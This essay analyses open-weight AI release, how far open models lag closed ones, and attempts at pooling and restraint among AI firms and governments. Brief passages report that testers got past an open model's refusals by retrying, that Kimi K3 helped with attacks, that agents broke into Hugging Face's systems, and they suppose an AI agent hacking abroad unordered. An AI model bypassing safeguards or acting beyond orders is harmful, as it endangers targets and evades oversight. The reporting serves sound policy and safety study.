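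A developer that is short of computing power can also release its model openly without losing many sales. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it couldn't serve them all, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Publishing the weights allowed other companies to host the model on their own machines. If Moonshot could serve only 60 of every 100 interested customers, these hosts could serve the other 40 without reducing its current sales. It would lose sales only if they also attracted some of the 60. A licence that requires the largest hosts to negotiate with Moonshot could let it earn some revenue from them.

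The weights of the newest models are also only a partial substitute for paid access. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialised Nvidia processors, so most people who want it will still pay someone to run it.

Release can also reduce what rivals can charge. According to Fortune (2025), one reason for leading developers to stay closed is that a rival could turn their technology into a cheap commodity. A laggard could see the same effect as a reason to release its model. In the first example, suppose that competition from C's free model costs A enough revenue to set its research back by 4. A gains 2 from the release but ends up 2 worse off overall, so C's gap falls to 33 instead of 37.

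There is some evidence that open models push prices down. OhmyNews reports that a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text) cost $14 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about $2.50 with Tencent's Hy4 and $0.60 with DeepSeek's model. These prices also reflect differences in quality and temporary discounts. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, cut prices after Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection released open models, and PYMNTS describes the cuts as a response. Those releases put more pressure on other inexpensive models than on the leading ones.

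Mladenovic and colleagues count better recruiting as part of a developer's own gain, and Meta's history suggests it can be important. Meta felt left behind in early 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT was getting most of the attention. GZERO Media reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to release the first LLaMA model to attract talent, publicity and investors. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta at first gave the weights only to approved applicants, and when someone leaked them, it tried to have the copies removed. A few months later it made Llama 2 openly available.

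A widely used model can also become a standard. Other companies write software for it and engineers learn how to adapt it, so both are more likely to choose the same developer's next model. In March 2026, Alibaba's models had more user-made variants on the model-sharing site Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined, according to Xinhua. Huawei says its Ascend chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day Moonshot released the weights. If many developers build on models that run well on Chinese chips, China may depend less on Nvidia.

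Governments can have reasons to encourage open releases. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, presents open models as a way to give poorer countries affordable AI and break an oligopoly of Western companies. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) treats Moonshot's release as part of a national achievement. These articles show how official media want others to see the releases, but they are weak evidence of why a private company like Moonshot would release its model openly.

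American developers make national arguments too. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power and that superintelligence should not be restricted to a few institutions. He also wants the United States to have the best open models and to remove rules that make it harder for American developers to compete. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that lighter rules for open models would help Meta compete with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with China.

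### Do laggards open and leaders close?

The broad pattern in 2025 and 2026 matches the prediction. In August 2026, the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were closed, while Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek led in open weights, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Z.ai and Xiaomi in China and Mistral in France have also released weights. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

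Independent tests suggest that most of these developers are behind. CafeF reports results from a set of professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of the tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came tenth with 5.4%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came thirteenth with 2.7%.

Some developers do both, however.

| Developer | Released openly, or promised | Kept closed |
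|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 | Its leading models |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open | Its stronger Muse Wonder models |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |

OpenAI's choices fit the race model if a developer decides separately whether to release each AI model. A leader's closest rivals learn little from a model weaker than their own, so the leader can release such a model and gain the benefits of openness without losing its lead. OpenAI also released the code and weights of GPT-1, its first language model, long before it had such a valuable lead to protect.

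The overall pattern still only weakly supports the model, because leaders may be closed for another reason. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money by controlling access to their best models. A developer with many paying customers has more to lose by releasing its model openly, even if it doesn't care about its rank. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a developer that publishes everything will find it hard to build a long lead when rivals can start from its latest model.

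Moonshot is the most difficult case for the prediction that developers have less reason to release their models openly as they approach the front. The closer a developer gets, the more useful its releases should be to the leader. Xinhua reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in overall intelligence in tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot nevertheless released K3 openly, and then K3.1 Pro. Its shortage of computing power may explain this, and K3.1 Pro may still be some way behind. The model beat Claude Opus 5.5 on only 16 of 37 tests, even in a comparison cited by CafeF that uses Moonshot's own figures.

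Moonshot's releases may also help other Chinese developers more than they help Anthropic. In the race model, those developers matter to Moonshot only if one of them becomes its best rival. But they compete with Moonshot for many of the same customers, so the model may understate what Moonshot gives up by releasing openly.

A developer that trails its rivals can change its release policy while still behind, as Meta has. According to Entrepreneur, Zuckerberg used to say that releasing AI didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling it wasn't the company's business. Meta changed its strategy after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025. It returned to open release in August 2026 and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

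When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it based the release on an older model. Its stronger Muse Wonder models remained available only through its own services, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it wants everyone to have access to "the best models", but its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed fits a commercial explanation better. Meta now sells access to models, so it can earn money from the newest one and use an older one to attract developers.

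Alibaba has also moved away from open release. In August 2026 it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had promised this for its most powerful series. Three months later it offered a preview of Qwen4-Max only through a monthly subscription that also includes its coding and office tools. It published no test scores and no plan to release the weights. Nothing suggests that Alibaba had overtaken the American leaders by then, so the race model would still predict an open release, but a subscription business gives Alibaba a reason to keep its weights closed even while it is behind.

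## What open release does to the race and to joint projects

When a company publishes its model's weights, every other developer gets a finished model without negotiating or paying, so open release resembles pooling without an agreement. But the publisher makes no promise about its next model, and it can't take this one back from anyone who misuses it. These differences decide whether open releases make a race less intense or an agreement harder to reach.

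### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific insights. He separately considers openness about safety techniques, capabilities (what a developer's systems can do and what it expects them to do next), and a developer's goals and governance.

His main concern is with open science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose an AI system works but needs six more months to make it safe. A leader a year ahead can do that work, but one only three months ahead must skip it or risk letting a less careful rival go first. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower.

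Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Outsiders may notice dangers that a developer misses, because it's easier to fool yourself about a system's safety than about its performance. Openness also makes a small group less likely to monopolise AI. Developers that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. In *Clopen AI*, an early response to the paper, Krakovna (2016) writes that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness and that many of them feared concentrated power.

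Bostrom's view of openness depends on what a developer publishes. He considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Openness about science and code has few downsides while advanced AI is far off, so a developer could start open and close later. But Bostrom points out that if a developer can reverse its openness policy, the policy is not a credible promise to share.

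Later events support that last point. He described OpenAI as having openness built into its brand, but its leading models are now closed. Meta and Alibaba, which released earlier models openly, have also kept their newest ones closed. His prediction about computing power has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. This doesn't fully test his prediction, because the leaders no longer publish their best methods. It is also unclear whether outside scrutiny helps safety more than it speeds up capabilities.

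His definition of openness doesn't mention weights. Code and papers explain how to train a model, but a rival still has to pay for the training. If the weights are released, the rival gets a model that someone else has already paid to train, though it still needs its own chips to run that model or train a better one.

### How far behind open models are

How strong most of these effects are depends on how soon an open model matches the best closed one. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

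This is a lenient test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those samples. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller, which is a reason to prefer a daily average to a snapshot.

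Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private tests may overstate it, since testers often run open models through outside hosts that can degrade their performance.

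In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. The main one requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

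Together these results put the gap at 4 to 7 months, narrower than the 6 to 10 months that AISI found for open models released from January to September 2025. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence because there were only a few. AISI also didn't tune its set-up to each open model, so its results may slightly understate what those models can do.

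Other measurements show longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier on its overall measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a more recent figure, from October 2026, for hacking skills.

| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
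|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| CAISI, general capability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A model can be near the frontier overall but further behind in a dangerous skill. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on important tests, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the latest of them on hacking. The lag between open and closed models is also a separate measure from the lag between countries. Epoch AI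 finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

### Catching up by research or by copying

A short lag could mean that open developers do good research of their own or that they copy the leaders. The difference matters for restraint because a developer that only copies can't overtake a leader that has paused.

Epoch AI finds some evidence of original research, such as DeepSeek's new algorithms. But larger advances, such as modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have the resources to run more experiments.

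Rivals can also reproduce a leader's ideas from public information or by hiring its staff. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. However, MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so reproducing ideas has not spared them compute-intensive research.

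Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks distillation could make training several times more efficient, but it calls the evidence patchy and doubts that this would make up for having a tenth of the compute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, but this is conjecture.

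Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 17 months behind if nothing else differed. A threefold gain from distillation would cut this to about 9 months, near the top of the measured range. The comparison is rough because the tenfold gap is in total spending on compute, while the growth rate is for training alone.

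None of these routes requires the leader to publish anything. A developer can distil a closed model through paid access, and the leader can respond by restricting that access. Open release also lets developers build directly on someone else's weights. For example, when outputs from DeepSeek's open R1 model were used to train Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, the largest of these scored 62% on a difficult science test and the smallest scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1 itself. The evidence doesn't show how far behind open developers would be without each other's releases. The leaders can use those releases too, so open release may not narrow the gap.

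### A shorter prize and more contestants

The leader's exclusive profit ends when an open model matches its own. If the leader earns the same amount each month until then, four months of exclusivity are worth one sixth as much as 24 months. A smaller prize should weaken the motive to race, but easier access to good models may also bring in more racers, and in several models of AI races, more racers mean greater danger.

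The earlier example of firms with a fixed budget can combine the two effects. Suppose that a catastrophe costs each firm 1 and the prize is also worth 1 if it lasts 24 months. The probability of catastrophe is then:

| Firms | Prize lasts 24 months | Prize lasts 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 31% | 11% |

The smaller prize makes far more difference than the six extra firms. This favours open release, but only if the prize consists of profits that competition from an open model can reduce. If the first developer could use its AI to gain lasting military dominance within four months, an open release after that would come too late to shrink the prize, which would stay at 1, and the extra firms would only add danger.

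Open release also doesn't cause the whole reduction. If an open model catches up after four months and a closed rival would have done so after six, open release shortens the leader's exclusivity by only two months. A leader that keeps bringing out better models can also stay four months ahead indefinitely. A short lag has not stopped the leaders from earning a great deal. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

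Open release puts pressure on the prices of the leading models. A software executive told Axios that use of open models had surged because the leading ones were "too expensive". In AISI's simulated networks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did not get as far.

Lower profits could slow research by leaving less money for it. Bostrom finds the overall effect on speed ambiguous if a rule or a change in norms pushes every developer towards openness, since sharing also avoids duplicated work. He thinks a single developer's decision to publish more probably speeds up progress.

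### Whether the leader can still pause

A leader with 24 months of exclusivity on a new model could delay its successor by six months and keep most of its lead, but a leader with only four months could lose its lead entirely. By shortening exclusivity, open release can therefore reduce the reward for winning a race while making it harder to slow down during one.

The measured lags of open models are close to the time a leader might need for safety work. In Bostrom's example, that work takes six months. A leader could finish it in time if open models were eight months behind, but not if they were four months behind and kept improving.

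However, a leading AI company's closest competitors are often other leading companies rather than open models. In Epoch AI's index, the best models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in February and early March 2026 scored between 155.3 and 157.7. The best open model in late April, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Even if nobody had released open models, none of the three companies could have paused for long without falling behind the other two.

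If those three agreed to pause together, open developers would become the main obstacle. How long the pause could last would depend on how much those developers rely on copying the leaders. Developers that only copied would run out of new material soon after catching up, while those that relied entirely on their own research would catch up within perhaps four to eight months and then move ahead. The evidence on copying suggests that real developers fall somewhere in between, so a joint pause without them looks feasible only if it is short.

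A narrower gap could also make open developers more willing to negotiate a truce, in line with Goldstein and Salib's argument about parity. But the truce would then need the consent of every additional developer that reaches the front.

### What a pool can still offer its members

A developer has less reason to join a pool if it can get similar results for free. Suppose a pool's model is worth 1 unit a month to each member for 24 months, but an outsider will publish an equally good model after four months. The free model lowers the value of membership from 24 units to 4, because the developer could use it for the remaining 20 months. A developer whose share of the pool's costs is more than 4 units does better to wait.

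The pool faces this problem even if it keeps its own weights secret. If it publishes them, outsiders get nearly everything its members get, and the largest stable pool in the earlier example of ten developers shrinks to three.

A pool can still offer its members benefits that a downloaded model can't, such as time on a shared data centre or a vote on safety rules, and it can deny these to outsiders. Open release therefore weakens the case for jointly building a model more than the case for jointly buying chips.

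A country whose firms can download free models has less reason to pay for a joint project, as long as the releases continue. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not copy any American restrictions on Chinese open models, because a ban would do the most harm to firms that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. It cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

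### Access that nobody can withdraw

Members of a closed joint project can threaten to cut off anyone who cheats. That threat is much weaker once model weights are published, because a cheater can keep using its copy whatever the owner does.

In the earlier club of ten, honest members get 50 per round and expelled members get almost nothing, so a 9% chance per round of catching a cheat is enough to deter cheating. If open models let an expelled member still get 40 per round, the club would need a 45% chance. If an expelled member could get more than 45.5, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

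The publisher can still withhold its next model, and an old copy loses value as newer models appear. But the publisher can't deny a public release to one party alone, so punishing a single cheat would mean withholding the next model from everyone, including parties that kept their promises.

The same permanence helps a laggard that doubts its host's promise to share, because the host can't take back weights it has published. But those weights don't protect the laggard from being shut out of a later, much more powerful system.

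Open release also makes agreements on restraint less effective unless governments reach them before the model is published. If two governments decide later that the model is too dangerous to use, they can ask large hosting companies to remove it, but they can't find every private copy.

### Publishing safety methods instead of weights

Most of these difficulties come from publishing weights, and they are much smaller when a developer publishes only a safety method. Such a method does little to help a rival build a powerful model, and nobody would want to withhold it as a punishment.

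Open release may also make the race safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability have a 60% risk of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1. If a published method halved the speed that every team gives up for a given level of precautions, that would be equivalent to doubling µ, and the risk would fall to 20%. If one team kept the method to itself, only that team would give up less speed for the same precautions.

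As with the safety research in the ten-developer example, few developers may pay for such methods, and some of the methods would also make models more useful.

Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work on how models function internally, requires access to the weights. A developer can meet some of this need without publishing them, for example by letting selected researchers study them on its own machines. Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

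### Spreading power and spreading misuse

Supporters of open release argue that it keeps any one group from controlling AI. When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he said that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have "AI superpower". AISI notes that users can also run open models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without fear that a provider will change or withdraw them.

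Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

How widely power spreads also depends on who owns the chips. Bostrom expects that when algorithms are free, influence will depend on computing power, so its distribution will stay closer to that of existing wealth and government power. Releasing model weights has a similar effect, because a small firm can download a leading model but can't run as many copies as a large company can. Bostrom also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check. If they all derive from the same published model, they may share a flaw and fail together.

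The case against open release is strongest for skills that let one person do great harm. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has an independent 1% chance per year of misusing it catastrophically. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 10% with ten holders and about 63% with a hundred. Giving the model to more people helps only if they can stop such an attack as easily as one of them can launch it.

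Safeguards do little to reduce that chance once the weights are public. Developers can monitor and ban users only if they control access, and users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection.

Evidence on hacking suggests that attackers can sometimes act before defenders. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before all users have received the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, similarly says that a gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

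The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with open models. This makes a delay between closed and open release useful even to people who favour openness. Governments seeking restraint could try to lengthen the delay for dangerous skills without ending open release. So far, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks applies to certain closed frontier models and reportedly leaves out open ones.

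## What firms and governments have pooled so far

Open models are available to everyone without an agreement, but most sharing between rivals starts with a promise. AI firms and governments have promised to share information, change their pace of development, and pool the chips, money and methods used to build AI. Some of these promises require almost no sacrifice to make, so we first need to establish when a rival should believe one.

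### When a promise changes a rival's mind

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early account of what makes AI firms cooperate. They focused mainly on restraint because they feared competition would lead firms to spend too little on safety. They argued that a firm is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same, and that four payoffs also matter: what everyone gains if all cooperate, what a firm loses by cooperating alone, what it gains by defecting alone, and what everyone loses if all defect.

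These are the four payoffs of the stag hunt in the first section, where a party had to be 67% confident that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself. Raising either payoff from cooperating, or lowering either payoff from racing, by one point reduces that threshold to 50%. Askell and colleagues recommend steps including joint safety research, more outside scrutiny and rewards for high standards.

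A pledge increases trust only if developers that intend to race are less likely to sign it. Suppose a developer is 60% confident that its rival will cooperate, but needs to be more than two-thirds confident before it will cooperate too. If every developer would sign the pledge, the rival's signature doesn't change that confidence. But if cooperative developers always sign and those that intend to race sign only half the time, a signature raises it to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, and the developer cooperates. The pledge works if it deters more than a quarter of the developers that intend to race. It can do this by costing money, exposing secrets or making a breach easy to see.

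### CERN, ITER and SEMATECH

Governments and firms pooled research long before modern AI. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva, ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in France, and SEMATECH was a consortium of American chip makers.

| Project | Who paid | Who could use the results | Military or commercial advantage | Whether members stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, founded in 1954 | Member states, according to national income | Everyone, because CERN publishes its findings | Distant; its convention rules out military work | Mostly; Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983 |
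| ITER, agreed in 2006 | The European Union pays about 45%; China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9% each | All seven members | Possible, but the reactor will not sell power | The United States left during the design phase and returned in 2003; all seven have stayed since signing |
| SEMATECH, founded in 1987 | 14 chip makers and the US government, about half each | Members first, then other buyers of the improved equipment | Close | Three firms left within about six years |

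In the earlier example of freely available research, a stable pool has at most three members. But CERN has about 25 member states, partly because membership brings benefits that outsiders can't get from reading its papers. Members vote on what to build, and their firms and citizens have better access to CERN's contracts and jobs.

ITER's members could not withdraw in the first ten years, and any member that leaves later must still pay its share of construction. Members contribute mostly by making components at home, so much of the money goes to their own industries. This keeps them committed but slows the project. ITER was originally due to start operating in 2016, and research is now scheduled to begin in 2034. The United States and China have both stayed, which shows that rivals can build something together when neither expects it to decide who is stronger.

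SEMATECH is the closest parallel to AI. Its founders were losing sales to Japanese firms, and the US government paid half the cost because it didn't want its armed forces to depend on foreign chips. The members first planned to develop manufacturing methods together. *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes how firms were reluctant to reveal their own methods, so the consortium turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers.

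*High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tests whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or simply to avoid duplicating it. Irwin and Klenow estimate that members cut their total research spending by around $300 million. This fits Kamien and colleagues' result that firms do less research of their own when they share results. It suggests that an AI consortium could save money without speeding up progress, although better suppliers may also have made each dollar of SEMATECH members' research more productive.

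SEMATECH's members also came from one country and faced the same foreign competitors. The consortium is therefore better evidence that firms will pool resources against an outside rival than that they will pool resources with one.

### What AI firms tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum is a very limited form of pooling. It publishes guidance on safety testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities.

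The Forum's founders and several philanthropists also set up a safety research fund of more than $10 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent nearly 600 times as much on computing for training, research and internal use. The fund's small size fits the free-riding model, but it might only mean that firms prefer to do safety research themselves, where it can improve their own products.

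Anthropic and OpenAI went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each firm risked embarrassment and gave a competitor's researchers a closer look at its models' faults. They could limit that risk by agreeing on the exchange beforehand, so that neither had to expose itself alone. Askell and colleagues would call this lowering exposure. But the tests covered models already on sale, so neither firm learned how far ahead the other was internally.

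### An alert channel between the United States and China

In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the purpose in nearly identical terms as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China uses "AI".

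Chinese and US officials had already held a first AI dialogue during that month's trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had also discussed AI risk in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden.

The next exchange was due by November. Before travelling to China that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

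Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel would first need each government to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree, he says, on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

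In one likely case, an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country without anyone ordering it to. The state under attack might think this was deliberate and strike back. A prompt warning would help both sides, and the state that gives it loses little beyond some embarrassment and some information about its systems. The game is therefore close to a stag hunt in which a state that cooperates when the other doesn't risks little, like the avoidance of mistakes that Babic and Wong describe. But the channel is only a statement of intent until the governments require companies to report such incidents.

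Bessent said that the two leaders also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He presented this as a major achievement. The agreement is a form of restraint, but neither state could easily verify the other's compliance, because each could keep an officer in the chain of command who approved whatever the machine recommended. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

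Actions taken the same month suggest competition instead. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. American companies lose business under these limits, while the promises made in Shenzhen have so far required little of either government. VOA also reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead, which rules out pooling the means of building AI.

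Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests in the same article that these limited results may be close to the most that relations now allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. By Goldstein and Salib's argument about parity, a narrow gap should increase interest in a truce, but only if both sides doubt that they will win. The summits may also have been more about trade than AI. The two governments were trying to preserve a truce over tariffs, and both could announce an AI dialogue without making concessions on exports or chips.

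### Promises about pace

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new position matches two of the models of restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state pauses alone only when it has a large enough lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down. But a company that wanted to protect its sales would also drop the pledge once a pause became likely and expensive. So the change is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, but it does show that one developer's promise to slow down alone may not hold under close competition.

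In September the discussion turned to slowing AI development together. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The signatories did not have to give up anything, and most of them do not decide how fast a company develops AI. The letter is good evidence that researchers are concerned, and they may influence the firms that employ them, but it is poor evidence of what those firms will do.

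Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but his statement did not commit his company to anything.

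Altman's pledge resembles the conditional strategy in the model of Han and colleagues, in which a player starts by acting safely and then copies its rival. The pledge also creates risks for the company, because an outside evaluator who can see internal models may discover a shortcut that the company would rather hide, and each person with access could leak information.

This makes embedded evaluators more informative than general support for pacing. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to keep evaluators out, because it wants its rivals to slow down while it races in secret, whereas a player in a stag hunt gains by letting a rival see that it is holding back. If a company gave evaluators full access to its largest training runs and let them tell competitors what they found, its rivals would have grounds to believe it was playing a stag hunt. Access to selected models, with reports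 only to the company, would show much less. A company could still have reason enough to offer it, because it might reassure customers and investors.

The pledges are also consistent with Anthropic's decision in February, because a company may refuse to pause alone and still be willing to pause if others do. But neither company promised in September to develop more slowly, so the evaluators could at most provide the observation that a later agreement would depend on.

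### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord does not limit how fast any company may develop AI. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

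Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, especially for skills that could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. An internal team and then an outside auditor check whether the monitoring works, and both report to a committee of independent board members. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will also meet regularly to work out common standards, but the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

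More definite terms followed on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum.

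Deadlines let outsiders check part of the accord, because they can see whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But complying costs firms of this size little, so even a developer that intended to race would probably do it. The audits also don't shorten the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because they cover a company's safeguards rather than its speed, and the reports go to its own board. Rivals therefore don't learn from them whether the company is holding back.

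The accord fits better with Bueno de Mesquita's point that firms may support common rules out of self-interest. However, Gan calculates that labs racing each other partly offset the effect of such rules.

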